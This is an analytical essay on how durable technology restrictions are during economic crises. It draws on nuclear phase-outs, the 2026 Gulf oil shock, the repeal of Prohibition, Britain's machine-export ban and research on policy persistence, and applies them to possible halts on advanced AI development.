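# Do technology bans survive economic crises? Evidence for the durability of AI restrictions

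## What counts as a ban surviving a crisis

A technology restriction is any legal limit on developing, building or using a technology. Governments have restricted nuclear reactors, offshore oil wells and genetically modified crops, and in hard times have had to decide whether to keep those limits. Some people now want governments to halt work on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No government has yet ordered a general halt, so any estimate of how one would fare in a recession or an energy crisis has to start with the older technologies.

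In March 2026, as a war in the Persian Gulf restricted oil and gas supplies, the leaders of Germany and Taiwan took opposite positions on returning to nuclear power. Germany had closed its last reactors in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called that exit "a serious strategic mistake" in January, according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that on 10 March he again regretted the exit but ruled out reversing it. On 21 March, ten months after Taiwan switched off its last reactor, President Lai Ching-te announced that two closed nuclear plants "meet the conditions for reactivation", according to AFP's *Taiwan leader says two nuclear power plants 'meet conditions' to restart* (2026).

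Taiwan's reactors were still off at the end of November 2026, and the goal of a nuclear-free Taiwan was still in its statutes, so the two cases can't simply be scored as one ban that survived and one that fell. Whether Taiwan's ban survived depends on how one defines a ban, a crisis and survival.

### Kinds of restriction, kinds of pressure

People use "ban" for laws that work quite differently. In the strict sense, a ban is a prohibition with no end date, which stays in force until somebody removes it. A moratorium is a pause that is meant to be temporary or has to be renewed. A phase-out ends an existing use by set dates, as the German and Taiwanese nuclear laws did. A funding rider is a clause in a yearly spending law that forbids an agency to spend money on an activity. Under a rider, an official may still have the legal power to lease seabed for drilling but has no budget to do it.

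A restriction's legal form determines whether its supporters or its opponents have to win a vote. Opponents need a majority to repeal a ban, but they can end a rider by blocking its renewal, which comes up every year. Under a phase-out, they can ask for a delay at each scheduled date until the last plant closes.

"Crisis" needs the same treatment, because at least five pressures go by that name:

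- A recession shrinks output and employment, so opponents of a restriction can argue from jobs.
- A price shock is a sudden large rise in the price of something the restriction makes scarcer, such as fuel or food.
- In a physical shortage, buyers cannot get enough of the thing even if they are willing to pay.
- A budget gap makes a government want the royalties and taxes that a forbidden industry would bring in.
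- Fear of losing to competitors needs no downturn, and may well be strongest in a boom.

Several of these can occur together. Taiwan's opposition parties put nuclear power to a referendum in November 2026. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that they cited stable supply, affordable electricity and the needs of the island's semiconductor and AI industries.

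They can also work in opposite directions. A recession usually cuts demand for fuel and so lowers its price, which weakens one argument for drilling but strengthens the argument from jobs. The crisis of 2026 has been a price shock without a world recession. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts world growth at 3.1% in 2026, down only slightly from 3.5% in 2025. A restriction that held through that year has withstood high prices, but this doesn't show whether it would withstand mass unemployment.

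### A scale of outcomes

Between "survived" and "fell" there is a good deal of room. Seven outcomes cover most of what governments actually do.

| Outcome | What happens to the restriction |
|---|---|
| Kept | The text and its enforcement stay as they were. |
| Kept with exemptions | The restriction stays in force, and the government permits a named use. |
| Delayed | The goal stays, but the date moves back. |
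| Weakened | Legislators or regulators narrow the rule for everyone, and part of it remains. |
| Lapsed | The restriction ends because nobody renewed it, without a vote to repeal. |
| Repealed | A deliberate legal act ends it. |
| Restored | A government brings it back after it was weakened, lapsed or repealed. |

These categories are not sharply separated. Enough exemptions amount to a weakening, and a delay renewed every year is hard to tell from a repeal. The classification also depends on the date chosen. According to DW's history of the German nuclear exit, a centre-left government won a gradual phase-out in 2000, a conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and Chancellor Angela Merkel returned to the exit after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The phase-out would therefore have been classed as "weakened" at the end of 2010 and "restored" a year later, and the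 restoration had more to do with an earthquake and tsunami than with the economy.

Taiwan's nuclear-free policy counts as "weakened" for now, the middle of the scale, though "repealed" may fit within a year or two. In May 2025, days before the last reactor closed, the legislature raised the maximum operating life of reactors from 40 years to 60. In the referendum of 28 November 2026, about 62% of valid votes supported abolishing the policy, according to preliminary results. World Nuclear News reports that the vote neither repeals the remaining phase-out provisions nor authorises any restart. Those provisions presumably include the nuclear-free principle in the Basic Environment Act of 2002, whose origin Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) describes.

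### Legal survival and practical survival

The scale records changes in the law, which may not match what happens to the banned activity. In Taiwan, the government that came to power in 2016 wrote a nuclear phase-out into the Electricity Act, and in November 2018 voters struck the clause out. Two months later the economics minister, Shen Jong-chin, still ruled out extending the life of any reactor or restarting one, citing public objection among other reasons. The reactors continued to close as their licences expired. Taiwan therefore counts as a repeal on the scale, even though all its reactors closed.

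Companies, like ministers, can prolong the effects of a restriction after it is relaxed or repealed. Dell'Anna and Zaba found in *Which EU countries could reverse their nuclear energy phaseouts?* that when the Belgian government tried to delay the closure of its reactors, their operator, Engie, resisted because it wanted to invest in wind, solar, batteries and gas plants. In Germany, the head of RWE, the country's largest electricity provider, has said that small modular reactors, the factory-built reactors that supporters of a nuclear revival often propose, are not a feasible investment for a private company. Repealing the German ban might therefore have little practical effect, at least without public money.

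A restriction can also weaken while its text stays the same, because the world around it changes. This is called drift. For example, a law that forbids reactors above a certain output might cover every reactor on the market when it passes, but few of them once manufacturers sell smaller models. Because legislators haven't voted to change the law, the outcome is still "kept". Poor enforcement also weakens a restriction without changing its text.

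Practical survival matters most to people who support a restriction because of what it prevents. But the law also matters, because while it stands, a company that wants to build must first win a political fight. Once the law is gone, the next price shock may be enough to bring investors back.

### The energy crises of 2022 and 2026

Energy markets began to tighten in 2021 as economies rebounded from the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 turned a tight market into a crisis, according to *Global Energy Crisis* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Russia cut its gas deliveries, and European gas prices rose very quickly. The benchmark price averaged 120 euros per megawatt-hour over 2022, nearly eight times the 2016 to 2020 average, according to IEA figures in a report by Ahmadova (2023). It peaked at nearly 340 euros on 26 August, according to GIS Reports' *Averting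 a full-blown gas crisis in Europe*. Oil reached its highest price since 2008, but the crisis centred on gas and the electricity generated from it. European governments cut consumption, filled their storage and bought more gas from the Americas, and prices had come down by the end of the year.

The second crisis began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within days Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. In 2025 the strait had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne trade in oil and oil products and 19% of its liquefied natural gas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Oil flows through it fell from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, Oil & Gas Journal reported in *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*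 (2026). The price of crude nearly doubled from around $65 a barrel before the war, according to AFP's *Energy firms brace for 'new era' despite Hormuz deal*. Brookings' *From chokepoint to crisis* (2026) ranks the disruption as the largest in the history of the oil market.

A ceasefire on 7 April did not reopen the strait. On 17 June the two sides signed a memorandum that lifted the American blockade of Iranian ports and promised ships free passage for 60 days. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell to $69 on 2 July. But Iran attacked ships off Oman, American aircraft struck Iran, and on 8 July President Trump declared the deal over (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). By 23 July Brent had reached $105.

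The oil shortage was at its worst in May but the price peaked in October, so a government that reconsidered a drilling ban in spring faced a different argument from one that did so in autumn. In May, Middle Eastern producers had halted 10.9 million barrels a day of output that they could not ship; by October the EIA put the figure at 2.5 million. Yet Brent averaged $124 in October, its highest since July 2022, because stocks had run down, attacks on tankers continued and the cost of hiring a tanker had jumped. The price dropped below $100 on 4 November. Gulf exports stayed above 80% of their pre-war level that month, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). Around the turn of the month, five more tankers struck mines, according to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and on 2 December Brent futures settled at about $95.

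The two crises also put pressure on different restrictions. The first was mainly a gas and electricity crisis, so it made nuclear phase-outs harder to sustain. The second is mainly an oil crisis, so it puts more pressure on limits to drilling. It affects nuclear restrictions mostly in places that burn imported gas, such as Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Iran Conflict on Natural Gas Prices* (2026) finds that the effect on gas is smaller than on oil and varies by region. Gas stayed cheap in the United States, where the EIA expected in August that prices would be below $3 per million British thermal units until November. The war itself is therefore unlikely to have put much pressure on American limits on building reactors.

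### Why the famous cases mislead

Reversed bans get more news coverage than bans that hold, which can make reversal look much more common than it is. Dell'Anna and Zaba's article, for example, is about which European countries might drop their nuclear phase-outs. An article about countries that kept theirs would be harder to sell. Suppose a hundred restrictions are in force when a crisis begins, and ten are reversed. If newspapers cover all ten but only five of the ninety that hold, two thirds of the cases a reader knows about will have ended in reversal, when the true share is one in ten.

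Counting only the bans still in force today overstates how often bans survive, because it leaves out those that were repealed. A sounder method is to list the restrictions in force just before a crisis and track all of them, including those nobody wrote about. The list should exclude restrictions that the crisis put no pressure on, such as a rule on genetically modified maize during a gas shortage.

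Even in a well-chosen case, the crisis may not have caused the policy change. A report by RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, credited the Iran war in its headline with Taiwan's turn back to nuclear power, but its text gives Lai's own reasons as changes in the law, fast economic growth and demand for low-carbon energy. The order of events supports Lai's account. The legislature had extended reactor lifetimes in May 2025. A referendum on restarting one plant failed later that year only because too few eligible voters backed it, according to AsiaNews' *Taiwan open to nuclear power, wants to reactivate two plants by 2029* (2026). In November 2025 the economics ministry approved a study that found restarts feasible at two plants, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. All of this happened before the first strike on Iran. Reactors that restart in 2029 also cannot relieve a shortage in 2026.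 The war probably made the announcement easier and may have brought it forward, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it ended the phase-out.

The same caution applies to restrictions that hold. Merz would need a majority in the Bundestag to undo Germany's nuclear exit. His Social Democratic partners reject a return to nuclear power, and he has refused to work with the far-right Alternative for Germany, whose votes could give him that majority. The exit therefore depends partly on the current makeup of parliament, which an election could change.

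## The case that crises break restrictions

Many people expect a bad enough crisis to end almost any restriction, even though Taiwan's turn back to nuclear power began before the war in the Gulf. Their argument depends on what the restriction costs and who notices, so it can hold even if voters don't change their minds about the danger.

Suppose a government bans a technology because it might cause a disaster. If the ban works, the disaster doesn't happen, so voters cannot tell whether the ban prevented anything. They have to keep believing in a risk they never see. That is easy in good times, because the ban only costs them the price of a slightly more expensive substitute, and few of them know why they are paying more. The companies that would gain from repeal do know, but a company that asks for it alone looks greedy, and many keep quiet.

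A price shock raises the cost of a ban without changing the risk the ban was meant to prevent. Suppose a country bans a kind of power station because of the risk of accidents, and so goes without 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, roughly the output of a dozen large reactors. The stations could produce a megawatt-hour (MWh) for 40 euros, and the market price is 60 euros. The ban therefore costs the country 20 euros on each of 100 million MWh, or 2 billion euros a year. Then a gas shortage pushes the market price to 240 euros. The banned stations don't burn gas, so their production cost would still be 40 euros, and the ban now costs 200 euros per MWh, or 20 billion euros a year. A fourfold rise in the price of electricity has raised the cost of the ban tenfold.

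Suppose also that voters would pay 5 billion euros a year to avoid that accident. They will keep the ban as long as the gap stays below 50 euros, but will want to drop it in the crisis year. If such a crisis comes one year in ten, they would do better to keep the ban throughout, because it costs 38 billion euros over the decade and prevents a risk they would pay 50 billion to avoid. The rising-cost argument is a prediction about politicians who look at this year's bills, and that prediction can be correct even where repeal is a mistake.

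The estimate is rough because another 100 TWh would lower the price. It also assumes the stations already exist. If companies still have to build them, repeal saves nothing in the crisis year, and the gap may be back at 20 euros by the time they open. The argument is therefore much stronger when a ban prevents companies from using something that is ready to run than when it prevents them from building it.

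Higher costs also bring a restriction's opponents new allies. When factories close and households fall behind on their bills, trade unions, consumer groups and a finance ministry short of money can join the companies that want repeal. Crises also weaken the procedures that normally protect existing law, under which even measures that pass by a few votes tend to last for decades. In an emergency, governments cut debate short, rule by decree or let a restriction lapse, as the US Congress did with its offshore drilling moratoria in 2008.

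Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, argue that crises rival elections as a cause of policy change in the United States, where the separation of powers makes it hard for the government to act. Some crisis laws are remedies for the crisis, while others are measures that politicians already wanted but could not pass in normal times. A crisis can create restrictions as well as end them. For example, the First World War helped bring in the American ban on alcohol, which the Great Depression later helped end.

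### The repeal of Prohibition

If legal form could protect a restriction from a crisis, it should have protected Prohibition. From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, transporting or selling intoxicating drink. Repealing it required two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so any 13 of the 48 states could keep it in force. Americans had never repealed an amendment. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) reports that in February 1929, opponents could not get the votes of a third of the Senate or a quarter of the House.

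Taxes on liquor supplied about a third of federal revenue in the decades before the First World War, and Congress could not easily give that up. The modern income tax arrived in 1913 and by 1918 brought in almost two thirds of federal revenue. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue in *The Price of Prohibition* that this new revenue is why Congress voted for the Prohibition amendment in December 1917, after more than half a century of campaigning by the temperance movement. They also attribute repeal to the need for revenue. Income tax receipts fell by 60% in real terms between 1930 and 1933, and Congress needed the liquor taxes again.

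Throughout the 1920s, supporters of Prohibition had also credited it with the economic boom, reasoning that wages no longer spent on drink went on useful goods. After the crash, their opponents made an economic case for repeal. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, the main repeal group, claimed that a legal liquor trade would raise about a billion dollars a year in tax and give work to the unemployed. Its leaders included the industrialists Pierre and Irénée du Pont, who had long said openly that they hoped liquor taxes would replace taxes on income and profits. In the 1920s that made them easy to dismiss as rich men who wanted a tax cut. But Kyvig reports that by 1931 the American Federation of Labor had set up a committee to campaign for legal beer, and the American Legion, which had a million veteran members, had voted by 1,008 to 394 to ask Congress to put repeal or modification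 to the states.

The Democrats' 1932 platform called for the repeal of Prohibition partly "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". They won the presidency and both houses of Congress that November. On 5 December, within minutes of the outgoing Congress reassembling, House leaders suspended the rules and allowed forty minutes of debate on a repeal amendment, which fell six votes short of the two thirds it needed. In February 1933 the Senate approved a repeal amendment by 63 to 23 and the House by 289 to 121.

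The states still had to ratify the amendment, and the wets did not trust the state legislatures, where rural districts that favoured Prohibition were overrepresented. Jouett Shouse, the Association's president, warned that 132 state senators, suitably spread over 13 states, could block repeal. The Constitution also allows ratification by special state conventions, a method Congress had never used. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3* describes how the Senate switched the resolution to that method during its debate. A committee of lawyers had a model bill ready, and 39 states passed convention laws within four months. In nearly all of them, voters chose between slates of delegates pledged for or against repeal, so the elections worked as referendums. About 21 million people voted, and 72.9% chose repeal. Utah became the 36th state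 to ratify on 5 December 1933, 288 days after Congress had sent the amendment out, according to Kyvig.

Beer came back even faster. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" but left their definition to an ordinary statute, the Volstead Act, which Congress could change by simple majority without amending the constitution. Nine days after taking office, President Roosevelt asked Congress to raise the limit from 0.5% alcohol by volume to about 4%. Congress agreed, and on 7 April 1933, eight months before repeal, Americans in 20 states could legally buy beer. Breweries could respond at once because many had stayed open making soft drinks, ice cream or cheese.

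Legalising alcohol brought jobs and revenue, but much less than its promoters had promised. A sponsor of the beer bill forecast 300,000 jobs and the brewers' association 500,000. Poelmans, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Estimates of employment gains attributable to beer legalization in spring 1933*, compared states that legalised beer at different times and added an estimate for manufacturing. They estimated a gain of about 81,000 jobs by June, which was still 5.6% of the non-farm jobs the country added that spring. Liquor taxes rose gradually, from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 9% in 1934 and 13% in 1936. Kyvig notes that in 1940 federal, state and local governments together collected about a billion dollars from them, the sum that campaigners had promised to the federal government alone. In a crisis, then, politicians vote on the claimed cost of a ban, which can be several times the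 actual cost.

### How much the Depression mattered

Historians disagree about whether Prohibition would have ended anyway. *Constitutional Choices* (2018) reports that most accounts attribute its end to its failure in practice, including widespread evasion and the resulting corruption, though the paper gives more weight to the political parties. Poelmans and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans drank 50 to 70% as much alcohol during Prohibition as before. In 1926 the states spent eight times as much enforcing their fish and game laws as enforcing Prohibition, Mayhew and Yan report, and New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923.

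Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that laws are rarely repealed just because they fail. When they wrote in 1994, several states still had statutes against adultery that nobody enforced, because nobody gained enough from repeal to organise for it. Congress could likewise have left Prohibition in place and stopped paying for enforcement, but it could not tax a trade that the constitution forbade. They quote a House leader of the repeal campaign, who said in 1934 that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years".

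That is one politician's guess, and votes taken before the crash are evidence against a purely fiscal explanation. In November 1928, when the economy was booming, 62.6% of Massachusetts voters backed repeal of the amendment. In April 1929, 63.3% of Wisconsin voters chose to scrap the state's enforcement law. According to Kyvig, some speakers at the 1933 conventions mentioned taxes and jobs, but more talked about local self-government, individual rights and crime. Delegates may not have given their real reasons, though, since liberty was a more appealing argument than liquor tax revenue.

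The votes in Congress are better evidence. In March 1932 a resolution against Prohibition won 187 votes in the House. Nine months later 272 members of the same House voted for repeal. The Depression was already in its third year at the first vote, so it can't explain the increase alone. An election took place between the two votes. The Democrats ran on repeal, the Republicans hedged, and members of both parties took the result as an instruction. Kyvig similarly argues that the parties were already moving apart on Prohibition, and that the Depression might have contributed little to repeal if voters had seen no difference between them. Because the split coincided with a Depression election, the result looked like a mandate. He thinks these circumstances were very likely necessary for repeal, and at least greatly hastened it. Mayhew and Yan call the causal story "cloudy", though they also find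 it compelling.

Most plausibly, failed enforcement turned people against Prohibition and the Depression determined when it ended. That supports only part of the rising-cost argument. In the invented example, the risk stays the same while the cost rises tenfold. But by 1930 many Americans no longer believed that Prohibition prevented much drinking or crime, so the benefit they saw in it had fallen before its cost rose. The case shows that an unpopular ban can fall in a slump despite constitutional protection, but it is much weaker evidence about a ban that people still believe in.

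Alcohol is also only a partial analogue for a reactor or an advanced AI system. Prohibition banned a product that millions of people already enjoyed, that they could make at home with simple equipment, and that had recently supplied a large share of government revenue. A ban on building a new technology initially deprives no one of a product they already use, and the government loses no existing tax revenue. A few large plants are also easier to police than thousands of stills. More than a billion people now use AI, which makes it more like alcohol in that respect, but a halt on more advanced systems could let them keep the ones they have.

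### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Britain's attempt to keep its textile technology at home is closer to a restriction on technology itself. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of machines for making cotton and linen, and it later extended the ban to other machines, models and plans. Older laws already barred skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad. The purpose was commercial advantage, not safety, but the government faced a problem that any control on know-how has to solve, because people could smuggle machines out of the country or leave with the knowledge of how to build them.

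Skilled workers and machines both left Britain despite the ban. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of its machinery, sailed for the United States in 1789, and had a mill running in Rhode Island within two years. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces among legal goods. As foreign workshops learned to make their own machines, the ban protected British cloth less and cost British machine makers more in lost sales.

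Parliament lifted the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of some machines, which in practice created exemptions to the export ban, and in 1843 Parliament repealed what was left. The repeal came just after the severe slump of 1837 to 1842, which fits the view that crises break restrictions, but the 1824 change came in a boom year. Evasion and the growing influence of free-traders explain both dates, while a slump explains at most one. The export ban had lasted nearly seventy years, through the wars with Napoleon and several financial panics.

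### Technologies that spread by default

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that general-purpose technologies spread by default. These are technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity. Demand attracts producers, competition makes the product better and cheaper, and lower prices increase demand. He finds very few historical cases in which a society refused such a technology. He adds that rivalry between nations, openly published research and the prospect of profit also drive AI. Suleyman still wants governments to try to contain AI, but he regards success as the exception.

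If he is right, a restriction on AI can come under strain without a price shock, because its cost rises each year as the forbidden systems improve elsewhere. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI that can replace human workers across most tasks would push growth in world output above 30% a year. They put the odds of this happening by the end of the century at about even, but warn against much confidence in the figure. They write that regulation could prevent it, but generally only with lasting global coordination, which may be infeasible when the incentives are so strong and the cost of training AI keeps falling. If one country stayed at 3% growth while its rivals grew at 30%, their economies would double relative to its own in three years, a higher cost than any restriction has carried during an oil shock.

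The comparison assumes that the rivals are free to go ahead. If every leading country observed a halt, nobody would see the growth they had given up, and that loss would be as hypothetical as the harm the ban prevents. Suleyman's historical argument also has a weakness. A technology that governments stop early never gets the chance to become general-purpose, and in hindsight it seems to have had little promise. Lists of inventions that transformed the economy leave it out, so they cannot show how often early restrictions succeed.

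## The case that restrictions outlast crises

People who expect restrictions to outlast crises argue that a law can stay in force for decades after most voters have stopped wanting it, because the conditions for repeal rarely coincide. Opponents need a majority, time in a crowded legislative calendar, and enough public interest for politicians to pick this law over others they might change. Ending Prohibition took a rich campaign group, a landslide election and a method of ratification that Congress had never used, and few laws attract that much effort.

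Even a party that controls the presidency and both houses of Congress can fail to repeal a law it opposes. Republicans held all three in 2017, after seven years of promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. They used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but the bill failed 51 to 49 because three Republican senators opposed it. That December Congress scrapped the penalty for going without insurance and left most of the law in place. *Congress in Reverse* (2020), a study of major repeals since the 1870s by the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, found that repeal is most likely when the majority party agrees internally and has just returned from a long spell out of power. Members who all dislike a law may still disagree about repealing it, because those who dislike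 it for different reasons may want different replacements.

### A century of close votes

The best measurement of how long laws last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who as a doctoral student at Stanford compiled histories of more than 800 US state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, this was the first systematic evidence on whether such votes still affect which policies are in force decades later.

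Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design to compare referendums that narrowly passed with referendums that narrowly failed. The study takes those within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%, and estimates the difference in later outcomes at the threshold. Comparing all laws that passed with all laws that failed would be misleading, because the laws that passed were more popular to begin with and might have been adopted anyway. But a measure that wins 50.3% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.7%, and rain on polling day could have reversed the results. If the two groups differ in later decades, the most likely reason is the result of the vote.

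Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points, and the effect was about as large 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed became law in the first years or decades after the vote, but this nearly stopped afterwards. Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRiSS notes that the effect holds across a wide range of topics and political settings. Smaller samples from the US Congress and from referendums in other countries show a similar pattern.

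The 40-point gap shows campaigners how much winning the vote matters, but the 80% figure is more relevant to whether a restriction lasts. That figure is generous, because the study counts a policy as in force if the state has that policy "or a version of it". A law that legislators weakened can therefore still count, as can one that they repealed and later restored.

The 100-year estimate relies on votes from the first quarter of the twentieth century, so every policy behind it had to get through the Great Depression, the Second World War and the oil shocks of the 1970s. But the study groups policies by years since the vote, not by calendar year. A burst of repeals in 1933 would appear at age 21 for a law passed in 1912 and at age 13 for one passed in 1920, and would be hard to see in the average. The results therefore show that most of these laws outlasted the crises, but not whether the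 crises led to additional repeals.

Important policies seem to last about as long as unimportant ones. Freitas-Groff scored each policy's importance on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on the state budget, and neither measure predicted persistence. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often repeal such laws.

Organisations that fund political campaigns had commonly assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff, replying to readers in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), suggested 50 to 100 years instead. In a simulation added to a later version of the paper, the effect of passing a measure was about 25% smaller after a century if the measure had more than 55% support, because a popular measure that loses tends to pass later. Policies that leave room for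 bargaining, such as taxes, may also persist less, since a failed proposal often returns in a weaker form.

Few of the 800 policies were technology bans, and Freitas-Groff warns that the data contain too few policies of any one kind to show whether a particular field differs. Most of the policies probably never faced the kind of pressure that a gas shortage puts on a nuclear phase-out. The study is good evidence that laws in general last a long time, but much weaker evidence about how long a law lasts when repealing it would make fuel cheaper for voters.

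### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff favours the explanation that salience, the attention a subject gets from voters and politicians, falls after the vote. A referendum tends to happen when interest is near a peak, since people had to care enough to put the question on the ballot, and interest then returns to its usual low level. The losing side may still have enough votes to reverse the result, but few people want to spend another year on it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in place.

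A law can last for decades because its repeal rarely comes to a vote. Suppose, using invented figures, that in any year there is a 50% chance that a majority would vote to repeal a law, but only a 2% chance that the question reaches a vote. The law then has a 1% chance of being repealed each year and a 60% chance of lasting fifty years. Now suppose that a price shock raises the chance of a vote to 50%. The chance of repeal that year rises to 25%, about what the law would normally face over 29 years, even though nobody has changed their mind about it. If the shock also wins over new opponents, as expected under the rising-cost argument, the chance is higher still.

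The mechanism that explains why laws last also explains when they are vulnerable. A crisis threatens the restrictions that it makes people notice. It may protect the rest, because legislators have limited time, and a parliament that spends its spring on fuel prices is unlikely to reopen its rules on modified crops. Attention also mobilizes a restriction's supporters, and it fades. If opponents need two years to draft a bill and find votes, prices may have fallen before they are ready.

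The evidence on salience fits this account, though Freitas-Groff describes the effect as "not hugely dramatic". Policies that affected more people directly, or that received more news coverage before the election season, persisted less. Importance made no difference, so an important law seems most likely to last when few people take an interest in it. A ban on a technology that newspapers write about every week benefits less from obscurity than the average state law does.

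Neglect helps a ban last because the ban stays in force by default, but it can also cause a moratorium that needs renewing to lapse.

### Laws that create their own supporters

Political scientists have usually explained durable laws differently, through policy feedback, in which a law creates supporters or opponents who then affect whether it lasts. The usual American example is Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and judge the programme "a tremendous political success".

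Coate and Morris (1995) offer an economic version in *Policy Persistence*. They theorize that a policy leads its beneficiaries to do things that make the policy worth more to them later. A tariff on imported steel, for instance, may persuade a company to build a steelworks that would lose money without it. Before the tariff, the company might have lobbied a little for it. Once the steelworks is running, the company will pay far more to keep the tariff, which can then persist even if everyone would have been better off without it.

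Freitas-Groff also looked for this effect and found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. The two findings are compatible if the effect is strong for a few programmes and close to zero for most laws. Medicare, for example, sends money to millions of people who know where it comes from, while a typical state referendum creates no such group.

*Persistent Unilateral Action*, by the political scientist Foster, separates the effect of feedback from the effect of legal form. It examines why some American executive actions outlive the presidents who took them, even though a new president can cancel them with a signature. Other actions end when the presidency changes parties. The "Mexico City policy", which bars foreign aid to organisations that provide or promote abortion, has ended under Democratic presidents and returned under Republican ones since the 1980s.

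Foster models this as a contest between two interest groups. The president sympathises with the reformers but Congress does not, and each group spends resources to influence both. If the reformers are strong enough, Congress passes a law. Otherwise the president acts alone and can change less. Later, a new president takes office, and both the president and Congress are hostile to the reformers. In Foster's illustrative example, the opposing group has a strength of 2, and the reformers need a strength above 3.5 to win a law. Reformers with a strength of 3 get only an executive action. That action survives the change of government if, once in force, it shifts the balance between the groups in the reformers' favour by more than 0.5, the amount by which they fell short of the threshold for a law.

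Without feedback, executive actions never last in this model, while laws always do, because a group strong enough to win a law from a hostile Congress is strong enough to defend it. Laws would therefore outlast executive actions even if both were equally easy to reverse, since stronger groups get laws and weaker ones settle for executive action. The same could be true of constitutional bans, which may last because the coalitions behind them were big enough to amend a constitution, not because the bans are in one.

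Foster's main example of a lasting executive action is federal cannabis policy. After Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012, President Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors to leave most of the trade to the states, though selling cannabis was still a federal crime. The industry grew, paid taxes and hired lobbyists. When Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the instructions in January 2018, Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, blocked 20 Justice Department nominations for three months until he got a promise that the department would not interfere. Two years after the withdrawal, federal enforcement had not visibly resumed.

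That policy, however, removed a restriction and so created an industry with money to defend it. Jordan and Moore point out in *Durable by Design?* that a regulation, by contrast, typically concentrates costs on a few companies, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else and often arrive far in the future. The companies know what they are losing and organise against the rule, while the beneficiaries may not know it exists. Jordan and Moore expect such regulations to be much less likely than pensions or health insurance to build political support for themselves. The climate policy record they cite supports this, since governments in Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain and the United States have cut back or dismantled measures.

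A restriction can gain allies if people earn a living from the alternative. A ban on offshore drilling benefits hotels and fishing fleets, and a nuclear phase-out benefits companies that build wind farms. It is doubtful in general that these groups are strong enough to protect the restriction in a price shock, since hotel owners and their guests also have to pay for fuel.

Some decisions last without defenders because their effects can't be undone. About three quarters of US executive orders have never been revoked. Orders that released, moved or reassigned government property or staff are about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked than others, probably because a new president gains little from cancelling an order after the land is sold or the files are public. Most bans don't have such permanent effects because they stop people from building things, but a phase-out that ends with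 the demolition of a power station does.

### What happens after the vote

Restrictions that protect the public closely resemble what Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, calls the most difficult kind of reform, which serves the general public without a powerful interest group behind it. Kelman was reviewing the work of Eric Patashnik, who followed several such reforms after they became law. "The political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted," Patashnik told the Niskanen Center. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that the reforms that last destroy the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbies around a policy and change the politics that follow.

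His cases include farm subsidies and airline deregulation, both of which later faced an economic shock. In 1996 Congress introduced fixed payments to farmers in place of subsidies that rose when crop prices fell. The agriculture committees, the farm lobby and the Department of Agriculture stayed as they were. When prices dropped in 1998, Congress voted emergency aid that year and in each of the next three, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies tied to prices. Airline deregulation, by contrast, survived. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and then closed the agency that had run it. New carriers came to depend on setting their own prices, and old ones rebuilt their networks. After the attacks of September 2001 reduced air travel, Congress gave the airlines cash and loan guarantees but did not return to setting fares.

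The comparison suggests that a restriction's durability may depend on what it leaves in place. If a country bans new reactors but keeps its trained engineers, its licensed sites and a ministry for promoting nuclear power, the old coalition is ready to push for repeal when a price shock comes. If those people have moved to other jobs, supporters of nuclear power have to rebuild the coalition before they can repeal the ban. Two cases can't establish this, and both concern economic reforms, not bans. But they show that shocks of similar urgency can undo one reform within six years and leave another intact.

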